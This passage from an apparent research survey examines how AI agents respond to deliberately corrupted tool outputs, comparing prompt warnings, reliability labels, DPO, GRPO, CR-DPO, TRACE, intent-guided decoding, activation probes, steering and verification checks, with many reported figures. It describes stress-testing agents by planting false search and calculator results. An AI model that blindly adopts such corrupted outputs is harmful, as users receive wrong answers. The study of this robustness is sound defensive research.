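But accuracy on the novels also fell, from 60.0% to 49.5%. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, which checks for one particular claim from the sub-agent's summary. An agent that relied more on its own memory of *Moby-Dick* could write a true summary and still leave that claim out. Across all documents, COMPARE lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and reduced adoption on matched documents by 9.8 points, which gives a break-even rate of about 31%. VERIFY reduced adoption by 4.0 points, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

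The results for the code interpreter are the most encouraging. COMPARE lowered adoption by 9.0 points and VERIFY by 9.8, and neither lowered accuracy when the outputs were correct. Agents that could correctly redo every calculation they doubted would stay accurate despite false alarms, but Qwen3-30B got only 65.6% of these problems right without a tool. If COMPARE had made it replace 10% of the correct outputs with its own answers, its accuracy would have fallen to about 97%, but it stayed at 100%. So here the instructions seem to have improved sensitivity, at least in the final answers. An agent may still have doubted a correct number and rerun the program before accepting it, which would only have taken more time.

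The better instruction also depended on the model. With the code interpreter, COMPARE lowered GPT-5.4 mini's adoption by 25.1 points, while VERIFY lowered it by 7.4. For GPT-5.4 nano, COMPARE lowered adoption by 7.1 points and VERIFY by 29.1. The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the difference, so a developer would have to test both on their model.

### Labels for sources and reliability

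A tool provider can attach a label to each result instead of giving a general warning. In principle this is better, because an accurate label distinguishes good results from bad ones, while a general warning applies equally to all of them. Yang and colleagues labeled corrupted search results with a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X), with a reliability of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95, or with the word "high" or "low".

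The labels did almost nothing by themselves. Average adoption stayed between 73.8% and 75.8%, compared with 75.4% without labels, and no label had a statistically reliable effect. With an added instruction to consider the labels, "low" reduced adoption by 4.0 points on matched questions, and "high" left it about the same. Among the sources, only X had a reliable effect, a drop of 3.0 points. The differences between Wikipedia, Reuters and anonymous posts were far too small to suggest that the agents trusted the first two much more.

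Numeric labels had less effect than worded warnings. The gap described earlier between labels of 0.10 and 0.95 was 2.3 points on matched questions, and it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The broken calculator's confidence score had been similarly ineffective two years earlier.

The researchers labeled only corrupted results, so the experiment can't show whether "low" would also make agents reject correct ones. The experiment does give a rough ceiling for what labels can achieve with these models. Even if a provider labeled every false result "low" and every true one "high", the models would still adopt about 70% of the false results on average.

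For GPT-OSS-20B, the presence of a label mattered more than its content. The model adopted 81.4% of the false answers without labels. With labels and the instruction to consider them, it adopted 67.2% when the label was "low" and 74.6% when it was "high", so even a favorable label reduced adoption somewhat. The useful part of this effect is the gap between "low" and "high". The rest is a general shift toward rejecting answers, which would probably affect true results as well.

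### Asking for a check in the middle of a task

In a second set of 480 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and its reasoning version, Kraishan prompted the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The multi-step tasks and the silent and explicit faults were the same as before.

The instruction made no measurable difference. The rate at which agents treated a result as a problem rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, both well within chance. For silent errors, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. False alarms didn't change either, so the test detected no change in either criterion or sensitivity.

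The test could have missed a small effect. The reported statistics imply an uncertainty range of roughly −3 to +5 points for the ordinary model and −3 to +8 for the reasoning model, which includes effects as large as VERIFY's in search. The test also covered only one model family. It is good evidence that asking a model to check doesn't fix the problem of silent errors, but weaker evidence that asking has no effect.

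Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found that a stronger warning had a small positive effect. Their agents searched a Wikipedia-like collection to answer questions that require facts from several pages. The researchers corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results and used a prompt to warn the agents that tool outputs might be unreliable. They scored answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

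The warning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.9 to 5.7 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.4 to 4.6. These gains are small compared with the loss from bad search results. Qwen scored 44.8 when all the results were correct and 4.7 when the system kept returning text from the wrong pages, which is lower than the 22.3 it scored with no search results at all.

The reported gains all come from conditions in which at least 30% of the results were corrupted. That is around or above the break-even rates for COMPARE, so these conditions favor suspicion, much like the half-wrong calculator test. The gains don't show whether the warning improved sensitivity or only shifted the criterion, or how much it would hurt performance with a search engine that is nearly always right.

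Zhang and colleagues also found that sounding doubtful is a poor sign of skepticism. When Qwen used more hedging words in its first step, it was more likely to fail. A warning that only makes an agent's language more cautious would look successful to a user who reads its reasoning, even though the agent could still follow the false result.

### Why some warnings work better than others

Kraishan suggests that the setting explains why his instruction failed where the 2024 disclaimer succeeded. The earlier models judged a single output on request, while his agents had to notice a problem while carrying out a planned task. The calculator experiments partly support this. In the accept-or-reject test without a warning, GPT-3.5 made about 126 mistakes, so it accepted at most 42% of the wrong results. When it instead had to answer the problems with a broken calculator, again without a warning, it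 got 77% wrong. Some of those may be its own arithmetic errors, but Sun and colleagues report that models tended to copy the calculator's number.

The setting can't be the whole explanation, because VERIFY was also used during tasks and cut adoption of wrong numbers by almost ten points. But those tasks were shorter. Each required the value of one expression, while a typical task in the other experiment included five user requests.

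Wording probably matters as well. The 2024 disclaimer made a claim about the world, that the tool is sometimes wrong, and a model that believes this has a reason to lower its cutoff. "Check whether the result is what you expected" makes no such claim. It also assumes that the agent expected something in particular, and an agent that looks up an account balance may have no idea what the balance should be. (The prompt already told the agents to keep going if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so they may have been as alert to failures as a short reminder could make them.)

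Neither wording gives the agent new evidence about the specific output. A general warning can justify more suspicion, but it doesn't help the agent tell 21 from 25. The more promising results came from prompts that added evidence or directed the agent to it: the checklist of planner failures, the extra query in VERIFY, and the comparison with a calculation the agent could do itself. COMPARE did little for recent papers, where the agent had no such evidence.

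The effect of model size is harder to judge. In 2024 the smaller models overreacted and the larger ones didn't. Of the six models of 2026, only Qwen3-30B clearly overreacted in search, while the similarly sized Gemma-4-31B hardly changed. Yang and colleagues didn't report results with the three instructions for the larger commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which had adopted about half of the false search answers when given no warning. Those models have more knowledge to check a result against, but a developer can't infer from the smaller models whether a warning would help the larger ones tell true results from false ones or just make them reject more of both.

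## Training and decoding methods that aim for both

Besides adding a warning to the prompt, developers can train a model on examples of right and wrong tool outputs, or change how it selects words. Several papers report that such methods help models resist false text without ignoring correct text. But when Yang and colleagues tried standard training methods on agents with a search tool, none clearly did both.

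### What each recipe rewards

Yang and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, on factual questions paired with synthetic search results.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate recorded examples. The basic version used 194 runs in which an agent received correct search results and answered correctly, so every example showed an agent accepting what it found. A "recovery" version added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B received a false result and resisted it, but neither version included examples of mistakes to avoid.

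Direct preference optimization (DPO) does include mistakes. Each example has a question, a corrupted search result and two continuations, one that resists the false answer (y⁺) and one that adopts it (y⁻). Training minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]).

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the resisting answer becomes more likely, and the adopting answer less likely, than in the original model. All 327 pairs began with a corrupted result, so a model could satisfy them all by rejecting every result. Fine-tuning on altered passages has the opposite fault, because it rewards accepting every passage.

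Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to the same prompt, and each gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The researchers used each of 452 questions twice, once with correct search results and once with corrupted ones, so the reward favored whichever source was right. This method fits the goal best, but when all four answers earn the same reward, none beats the average and the model learns almost nothing from them. That will often happen when the model doesn't know the right answer or reliably copies the false one.

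### Results for search agents

Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on their 418 search questions, which they had kept out of training. The task was the same as in training, but the texts came from real web searches, with the answers rewritten for the corrupted condition. Each cell gives accuracy with correct results, then the adoption rate with corrupted ones:

| Model | No training | SFT | SFT with recovery | DPO | GRPO |
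|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-30B** | 92.8% / 83.1% | 91.6% / 81.9% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 94.5% / 68.8% | 83.5% / 80.9% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 95.5% / 67.2% | 88.3% / 61.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

DPO was the only recipe that lowered adoption of false results for all three models. It worked best on Qwen3-30B, where adoption fell by 4.7 points and accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7. By the break-even calculation used for warnings, that tradeoff is worthwhile only if more than about 27% of search results are false. Sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6, while the criterion fell from 1.2 to 1.1, so the model became slightly more likely to reject any result but hardly any better at telling false results from correct ones. For the other two models, the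 changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

GRPO kept accuracy within one point of the untrained models. It lowered adoption by 2.5 points for Qwen3-30B, raised it by the same amount for GPT-OSS-20B, and barely changed it for Gemma-4-31B. All of these changes could be due to chance, and the Qwen comparison is also uncertain because the trained and untrained versions ran with different long-context settings.

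SFT did the most damage. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell 11 points and its adoption of false answers rose 12 points, and adding recovery examples reversed little of either change. Basic SFT reduced Gemma-4-31B's adoption of false answers by 6.1 points, the largest drop in the table, but also lowered its accuracy by 7.2 points. One possible reason for the damage is that both models were trained to imitate Qwen's runs. Their DPO examples also came from Qwen, but DPO used a learning rate one twentieth as high, so it probably changed the models less.

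Differences between test runs can be larger than the effects of training. Without training, GPT-OSS-20B adopted 68.8% of the false answers here but 81.4% in the main experiments, which used different runs. The margins of error cover variation between questions but not between runs, so even DPO's best result needs repeating.

Yang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation with the smaller Gemma-4-12B, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. They trained three versions, with 10%, 25% or 80% of the tool results corrupted. All three adopted false answers slightly more often than the original model (80.6% to 82.2%, compared with 79.1%), and their accuracy when tool results were correct fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

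The distilled models seem to have lost accuracy because they searched less. When search results were corrupted, they received the false answer on only 91 to 180 of the 418 questions, compared with 359 for the original model. The original model is right 45.5% of the time when it answers from memory. If the distilled model that received 91 false answers searched about a quarter as often as the original and otherwise matched its accuracy from memory, it would score about 58% with correct search results, close to its actual 58.6%. Each training example started after a search had taken place, so this training never rewarded the decision to search.

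### Training on both kinds of mistake

In 2024, Huang and colleagues had more success with DPO, although they tested a model that received one text with each question, not an agent that could search. Before any training, they had the model answer from memory and from the text, explain how much it trusted each, and then choose. This worked well for GPT-4o but poorly for Llama-3-8B, which tended to favor the text even after listing facts that contradicted it. In one case, the model correctly wrote that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It then accepted a text saying he had spent his 21 years as mayor in Philadelphia, because it had no information about whether he had been mayor anywhere else.

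Their training method, confidence reasoning DPO (CR-DPO), creates pairs of explanations:

1. The model answers a question from memory.
2. The researchers show it a text that gives a different answer and tell it truthfully which answer is right. Its explanation becomes the preferred one.
3. They then tell it the opposite. The explanation it writes for the wrong answer becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO makes the preferred explanation more likely and the rejected one less likely.

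In some pairs the text is correct and the memory is wrong, and in others it is the reverse. A model that always rejected the text would therefore get many pairs wrong, unlike in the DPO training for search agents.

Four of the six test datasets also supplied training examples. The other two, FreshQA and ClashEval, were new to the model. Averaging the published results within each group gives:

| Method | Correct texts, familiar datasets | False texts, familiar datasets | Correct texts, new datasets | False texts, new datasets |
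|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain reading** | 92.9% | 12.0% | 89.7% | 6.7% |
| **Explaining, before training** | 83.0% | 33.6% | 72.5% | 15.2% |
| **Explaining, after CR-DPO** | 84.6% | 52.8% | 78.2% | 21.3% |

Training improved the model's accuracy with both correct and false texts, including on the new datasets. If the model had only become more or less suspicious of the texts, its accuracy would have risen with one kind and fallen with the other, so it had become better at deciding which source to trust.

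Compared with plain reading, though, the trained model still loses accuracy when texts are correct. On the familiar datasets, it is more accurate overall if more than about 17% of texts are false, but on the new ones that threshold is about 44%. Part of this difference arises because Llama-3-8B could answer only 26% of the questions in the new datasets without a text, so its 21.3% accuracy with false texts is not far below what it could answer from memory. But it also rejected many correct texts. On FreshQA, accuracy with correct texts was 91.3% with plain reading and 70.0% after CR-DPO.

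The researchers also tested which parts of the recipe mattered. Training the model to imitate good explanations, instead of comparing good and bad ones, lowered the situated faithfulness score by 5.5 points on average. Training only on answers lowered it by 7.5. In a smaller version with one training dataset, GPT-4o's explanations led to scores 1.4 to 2.9 points lower than the model's own did on five of the six test sets. GPT-4o can use facts that the smaller model never learned, so imitating it may teach the smaller model to claim knowledge it lacks. The same could have happened when GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B imitated Qwen.

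### Training on debates

TRACE, which Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, introduced, trains a model on mistakes and corrections from a debate:

1. The model answers the question without a passage.
2. It then receives a passage and debates the answer for up to five rounds. A stronger model criticizes each attempt, and another model decides when to stop.
3. The system compares the attempts with the known answer and records whether the model's memory, the passage or both supported it. It discards questions where neither did.
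4. Training makes correct answers more likely and up to two wrong answers from each debate less likely.

For a wrong answer, the loss includes −ln(1 − p) for each token, where p is the token's probability. This term is close to zero when p is low and large when p is close to 1. TRACE also gives extra weight to the ends of answers and penalizes stopping too early, because models trained this way sometimes cut an answer short, writing "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom". The trained model does not need a debate to answer users.

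The main tests used ConFiQA, a set of questions that come with either correct or false passages. Some questions need only one fact and others need several. Answers had to match the expected wording exactly. Averaged over the three groups of questions, the results were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, correct passages | Qwen2.5-7B, false passages | Llama 3.1 8B, correct passages | Llama 3.1 8B, false passages |
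|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No passage** | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| **Plain reading** | 68.8% | 10.9% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| **Knowledgeable-R1** | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% | 47.0% |
| **TRACE** | 89.6% | 41.4% | 89.3% | 46.2% |

TRACE beat plain reading by a wide margin with both correct and false passages. With false passages, its lead over Knowledgeable-R1, an earlier reinforcement learning method, was smaller for Qwen, and it had no lead for Llama.

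The scores with false passages seem too high to come only from better judgment. A model that perfectly ignored a false passage should do about as well as it does without one, yet Qwen trained with TRACE scored 41.4% with false passages, compared with 28.0% for untrained Qwen without a passage. Questions that need several facts may explain much of this, because when only one of those facts was false, the rest of the passage could still help. On these questions, TRACE scored about 22 points above the untrained model without a passage. On questions that need only one fact, the difference was 5 points for Qwen and 2 for Llama. Training may also have taught the models the expected wording, which would raise scores with correct passages too.

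The debate seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. Replacing it with Qwen's ordinary answers with and without the passage lowered accuracy with false passages by only 2.1 points. Removing the terms that encourage complete answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with false passages and 4.7 points with correct ones.

TRACE did well when a passage contradicted itself, with exact-match scores above 90% for both models. Its results were more mixed when useful facts were scattered among irrelevant paragraphs. On HotPotQA, for instance, Llama scored 31.2% with TRACE and 37.1% with Knowledgeable-R1. Huang, Sun and colleagues don't separate results on test sets that resemble the training data from results on those that don't, and they leave tests with more realistic search systems to future work. It is therefore hard to say how well the training would carry over to new kinds of false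 passages.

### Choosing a source while decoding

Intent-guided decoding (IGD) needs no training. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, adjust the model's probabilities as it writes, much as context-aware decoding does, but their method can push toward memory as well as toward the text. It works as follows:

1. The model computes probabilities in three ways: from the user's full prompt, from the most relevant part of the text with an instruction to follow it, and from memory alone. The memory version averages three differently worded prompts.
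2. The system drafts an answer from the text and another from memory. If the answers differ, the memory drafts agree with each other, and memory favors its own answer by at least three to one, the system returns the memory answer. The full prompt must also not favor the text's answer.
3. Otherwise, the system adjusts each token where the text and memory versions disagree:

p_IGD(y) ∝ p_user(y) × [p_text(y) / p_memory(y)]^λ

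λ favors the text when positive and memory when negative. The system sets λ according to how large the disagreement is, how confident each version is, how well the evidence supports the favored answer, and whether the user asked for the truth or for an answer based only on the text.

Suppose a model is asked how many World Cups Argentina has won and is shown a false page that says two. The only candidate answers are "Two" and "Three", and the probability of "Three" is 30% with the full prompt, 90% from memory and 10% with the text version. With λ = −0.5, the odds of "Three" rise ninefold, from 3:7 to 27:7, and its probability becomes 79%. With λ = +0.5, the odds fall to a ninth of 3:7 and the probability drops to about 5%.

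Jin and colleagues tested five models on three datasets with correct texts and three with false ones. In the test below, the prompt told every model to prefer the truth if the text seemed misleading, so plain reading also came with a warning. The break-even rate is the share of texts that must be false for IGD to improve overall accuracy:

| Model | Correct texts, plain | Correct texts, IGD | False texts, plain | False texts, IGD | Break-even rate |
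|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B** | 84.7% | 82.3% | 17.3% | 65.7% | 5% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 86.2% | 81.4% | 30.0% | 73.9% | 10% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 83.7% | 79.7% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 14% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 71.9% | 69.1% | 13.4% | 42.6% | 9% |
| **Phi-4** | 81.3% | 77.3% | 32.5% | 56.9% | 14% |

These are large gains for a modest loss, and models using IGD still drew on the texts they were given. On the datasets with correct texts, the models answered only about 44% of questions correctly without the text, but about 78% with the text and IGD. When the prompt instead told Qwen2.5-14B to follow the text strictly, IGD raised the rate at which it gave the false text's answer from 82.5% to 90.1%, which was correct under that instruction.

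But the false texts concerned questions the models knew unusually well: they got about 68% right without a text. If the false texts had come with the harder questions from the other three datasets, the models could have answered far fewer from memory, and the break-even rates would have been higher. The method also has many thresholds and no separate set of questions for choosing them. Jin and colleagues found that stronger corrections recovered more true answers but also overrode more correct texts, so a developer would have to choose the settings again for a new source.

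IGD's large reported advantage over the 2024 method, in which a model explains its choice without special training, is weak evidence that IGD is better. Jin and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B scored 8.8% with the 2024 method on trivia questions with correct texts, whereas Huang, Chen and colleagues had reported 86.7% for the same model on a similar test. The low score probably reflects a problem with the prompts or with recognizing the answers.

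Using IGD in an agent would also take more work. The method assumes a short answer that the model can draft in advance, while an agent may need to decide whether to search again or which file to edit. It needs five sets of probabilities for each token, including the three for memory, and many companies don't give outside developers the full probabilities. Neither IGD nor TRACE has been run on the search-agent tests in which the standard recipes did poorly, so the difference in results may be due to the tests as much as to the methods.

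### Training an agent to report its confidence

Several of these methods depend on a good estimate of whether an answer is right. *The Confidence Dichotomy* examines how tools affect that estimate, using the confidence that Qwen2.5-3B reported in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 88% without a tool to 95% after training with a search engine. On difficult mathematics problems, it fell from 97% without a tool to 87% after training with a code interpreter.

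The paper then trains search agents to report more accurate confidence. A simple reward for an answer with reported confidence s is

reward = k − (s − k)²,

where k is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An agent with a probability p of being right earns the most by reporting s = p, and its expected reward is then p². When p is small, getting slightly more answers right barely raises the reward, so the agent can do almost as well by giving a poor answer and admitting it. In one test, accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3% under this reward, although the reported confidence became much more accurate.

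A revised reward gives 1 + b(1 − (1 − s)²) for a correct answer and −bs² for a wrong one, if both confidence terms have the same weight b. Reporting s = p still maximizes the expected reward, which is now p + p² when b = 1, so the agent always gains from getting more answers right. Accuracy on the same test was 45.5%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 53 to 30 percentage points.

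Some of this improvement carried over to new questions. The agents had trained on two question sets using a stored copy of Wikipedia. On a third set, the same model's confidence gap fell from 61 to 19 points, and its accuracy rose slightly. Its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With live web search, AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.82 for Qwen2.5-3B but fell from 0.83 to 0.77 for Qwen3-4B.

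Training can lower an agent's confidence without making it much better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On an easier mathematics set with a code interpreter, training cut the confidence gap from 15 to 6 points but raised AUROC only from 0.62 to 0.64, because the agent had mostly learned to report lower confidence. None of these tests used deliberately corrupted tool outputs, so they can't show whether an agent with better confidence estimates would reject more false results.

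### Signs of corruption inside the model

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of corruption in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded these right after the code interpreter's first output. Then they fitted a probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of the activations, to separate corrupted outputs from correct ones, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the output.

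The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. If suspicion follows the usual bell curves, 0.993 corresponds to a d′ of about 3.5, whereas the earlier estimates from agents' behavior were below 1. If 1% of outputs contain errors, and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct output, a detector with this d′ could catch about two thirds of the errors while rejecting about 1 in 1,000 correct outputs.

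So a model can accept a wrong number even though its activations contain enough information to flag it. Memorization of particular problems can't explain the result, because the researchers tested the probe only on problems it hadn't been fitted to.

The probe's result doesn't show that the model knew the number was wrong. The probe learned from hundreds of labeled outputs, and it could pick up any feature that differed between the correct and wrong ones, whether or not the model used that feature in its answer. All the wrong numbers came from the same scaling and sign-flipping procedure, and many were off by large factors, up to about 100. The probe may have detected an unexpected minus sign or an unusual number of digits, which wouldn't help it catch wrong output from a program with a logical mistake. A better test would fit the probe on one kind of error and try it on another, or on a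 different tool.

### Steering the activations

If the activations do contain a usable warning, strengthening it might make the model act on it. Yang and colleagues averaged the difference between activations after corrupted and correct outputs on 200 problems, and added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote. They then tested the effect on 100 other problems, with corruption of the same kind. Each cell gives accuracy with correct outputs, then the adoption rate and accuracy with plausible wrong ones:

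| Strength | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% / 58% / 23% | 100% / 28% / 17% | 100% / 46% / 28% |
| **+0.25** | 100% / 45% / 29% | 99% / 25% / 7% | 99% / 42% / 29% |
| **+0.5** | 99% / 40% / 18% | 95% / 29% / 7% | 96% / 39% / 28% |
| **+1** | 10% / 3% / 2% | 24% / 23% / 10% | 87% / 31% / 27% |

The best result was for Qwen3-30B at a strength of 0.25. It adopted 13 fewer wrong numbers, solved 6 more problems out of 100, and did no worse when the outputs were correct. In more than half of the cases where it avoided a wrong number, it still didn't reach the correct answer, and the gain of 6 problems could partly be chance. At full strength, the same model adopted almost nothing but solved only 10% of problems with a working interpreter.

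At full strength, GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate fell by 15 points, but the share of runs without a usable final answer rose from 23% to 41%, so the lower adoption rate didn't mean that it was solving more problems. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy with wrong outputs fell from 17% to 7% at a strength of 0.25, although its adoption rate hardly changed.

Steering Gemma the other way, toward the activations that follow correct outputs, raised its accuracy with wrong outputs to 36% at a strength of −0.5, but adoption was 29%, almost the same as the 28% without steering. Moving along this direction therefore does not simply make the model more or less trusting, even though the direction separates the two groups well. A developer could instead use the probe to trigger another check without changing the model's activations, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

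## Checking a doubtful output and what to do after rejecting it

Before accepting or rejecting a doubtful output, an agent can rerun a calculation, open the source table or query another tool. Each check takes time and money, and an agent that rejects the output still has to find an answer another way.

### When a check pays

Let w be the probability that an output is wrong, given how suspicious it looks. As before, L_A is the loss from adopting a wrong output and L_F is the loss from a false alarm. An agent that can't check does best by choosing the option with the smaller expected loss:

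loss without a check = min(w × L_A, (1 − w) × L_F).

Now suppose a check flags a share H of wrong outputs and a share F of correct ones, and the agent follows its verdict. Then

loss after a check = w(1 − H) × L_A + (1 − w)F × L_F.

The check is worth making if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs.

Take the agent that is about to delete files because a tool reports that a backup exists. Suppose such reports are false 2% of the time, and a second backup takes 5 minutes. The agent can look in the backup folder in 1 minute, which catches 90% of false reports but wrongly contradicts 5% of true ones. The expected losses in minutes, including the minute for the check, depend on how much work the files would take to replace:

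| Work to replace the files | Delete without checking | Make a second backup | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 minutes** | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| **1,000 minutes** | 20 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| **10,000 minutes** | 200 | 4.9 | 21.2 |

Checking is the best choice only in the middle row. For low-value files, checking takes a minute and would prevent a loss of only about 0.7 minutes. For the most valuable files, the agent should make a second backup even if the folder seems to confirm the report, so checking can't change what it does.

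Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a similar result for facts that an agent has stored from earlier sessions. An agent can send printed documents to a sixty-day-old shipping address without checking it, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. If the available check is imperfect and the potential harm is high enough, the agent should decline to act without checking at all. In simulated tasks, checking every relevant fact raised success from 68.2% to 74.6%, and a rule based on this idea achieved 73.9% with 38% less spending on checks.

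*Sherlock* (2025), which studied where to place checks in multi-step work, found that a single check could make a task up to 28.9 times slower and 53.2 times more expensive. Checks are also less often worthwhile when errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for false citations, concludes that language models are worth using for this only where false citations are common or a person reviews the citations they flag.

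On the other hand, a wrong output early in a long task can spoil everything built on it, which makes L_A larger. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines*, give a simple model of this. Each step introduces a new error with probability g, and a check catches an inherited error with probability ρ. The share of corrupted results then follows

m(next) = g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ) × m(now).

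If g is 2% and nothing is checked, a third of results are corrupted after 20 steps, and eventually all of them are. If a check catches only half of the inherited errors, the corrupted share settles at about 4%. The model assumes that errors are independent and that no check can repair a newly made error, and it was tested only in simulations.

Models often ignore the cost of checking. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models scenarios that stated how reliable a partner was and what each action cost. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was to skip an available test, but Gemini 3.8 Flash ran a test in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. Six of the seven models ran a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose optimally at every stage in 314 of all 324 scenarios. This shows that models can follow the rule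 when they are given the numbers, but an agent with a real search engine has to estimate them.

### Asking the same source again

The simplest check is to repeat the query. Let s be the probability that a wrong output comes back unchanged, and assume that a correct one always does. If the two outputs agree, the probability that both are wrong is

ws / (ws + 1 − w).

Suppose w is 10%. If the tool repeats one in ten of its errors when queried again, agreement between the two answers lowers the probability of an error to about 1%. If it repeats nine in ten, the probability falls only to about 9%. If it repeats them all, as the corrupted code interpreter did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the probability stays at 10%.

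A check can also share its errors with the output in less obvious ways. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about company finances. When all the evidence contained wrong values, every answer was an unflagged error unless the system checked it. A check that used the same evidence reduced unflagged errors to 65%, and a check against an independent source reduced them to 23%. Repeated answers from the model agreed with each other just as often as before, 59% of the time, even though none of them were right. (The systems were weak to begin with, since half of their answers were unflagged errors even with correct evidence. The figures also leave out any correct answers that the checks flagged.)

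An agent learns most from a check that would come out differently if the output were wrong. It can check a claimed solution to an equation by substituting the number back in. It can check a store's revenue figure by looking up the store in the original table instead of rerunning the same summary.

### Mandatory and optional checks

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared four ways of building a mathematical agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic. In the corrupted trials, hidden software replaced the result of one tool call with a wrong value.

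- **No verification:** The agent uses its tools and submits an answer.
- **Mandatory reflection:** After the agent submits, a prompt tells it to check its reasoning, tool use and answer, then submit again.
- **Optional fresh reviewer:** The agent may ask a new copy of the model to judge a result. The copy sees the problem and the result but not the agent's reasoning.
- **Optional structural check:** The agent may call a tool that tests a result by a different method, such as substituting the roots of an equation.

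The table shows accuracy in trials with a wrong tool output, and how often each agent flagged a correct output as wrong. The last column is the same for both models:

| Design | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No verification** | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) | not applicable |
| **Mandatory reflection** | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) | 3.2% (1 of 31) |
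| **Optional fresh reviewer** | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) | 0% (0 of 31) |
| **Optional structural check** | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) | 0% (0 of 31) |

When the tool outputs were correct, accuracy was 100% except that Haiku missed one problem under each optional design.

The optional checks helped little because the agents seldom used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 corrupted trials and the structural check in 19 of 55. All but one of the trials in which they used a check ended with the right answer, but this may overstate how well the checks work, since agents may use them mainly when the error is already easy to see. In one trial without a check, Sonnet had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. It correctly worked out 7,240, then accepted the tool's answer of 0, although the correct remainder is 1.

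The study's 31 problems are enough to support the claim that reflection helped Haiku. Among the problems with valid trials under both designs, the two designs gave different results on eight. Reflection was right on all eight, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. For Sonnet, the designs differed on five such problems, and reflection was right on all five, which is weaker evidence.

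The study is too small to show whether reflection causes more false alarms than optional checks do. The difference between 3.2% and 0% is one problem for each model, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17% for reflection and up to 11% for the optional checks. The study also can't rule out a small loss of accuracy when outputs are correct, because 31 problems are far too few to detect a one-point loss. By the break-even formula used for warnings, a loss of that size would outweigh Haiku's gain of 27.6 points unless more than about 3.5% of outputs were wrong.

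The perfect scores also depended on favorable conditions. The fault affected only one call, so an agent could get the true value by repeating the call, as happened in 11 of the 55 corrupted trials with reflection. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without a tool, so an agent that rejected the tool's output could still answer correctly.

### Rejection is worth only as much as the fallback

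After an agent rejects an output, its answer is right only if its fallback is right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the agent rejects every output that a check flags, which includes 90 of the wrong ones and 45 correct ones. If the fallback is right 90% of the time, the agent gains 81 right answers and loses about 5. If the fallback is right 20% of the time, the agent gains 18 and loses 36, so it would do better without the check.

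In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues measured the fallback by adding a condition that most earlier experiments lacked, in which the tool returned no evidence. They compared this with conditions in which it returned correct or wrong evidence, keeping the agent's prompt, actions and eight-step limit the same. They used the same HotpotQA questions as in their test of warnings, again scored by F1, and FEVER claims, scored by accuracy.

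A comparison of the three scores also shows how unreliable a tool can be before the agent would do better with no evidence at all. The last column gives the share of questions with wrong evidence at which that happens:

| Model and test | Correct evidence | No evidence | Wrong evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
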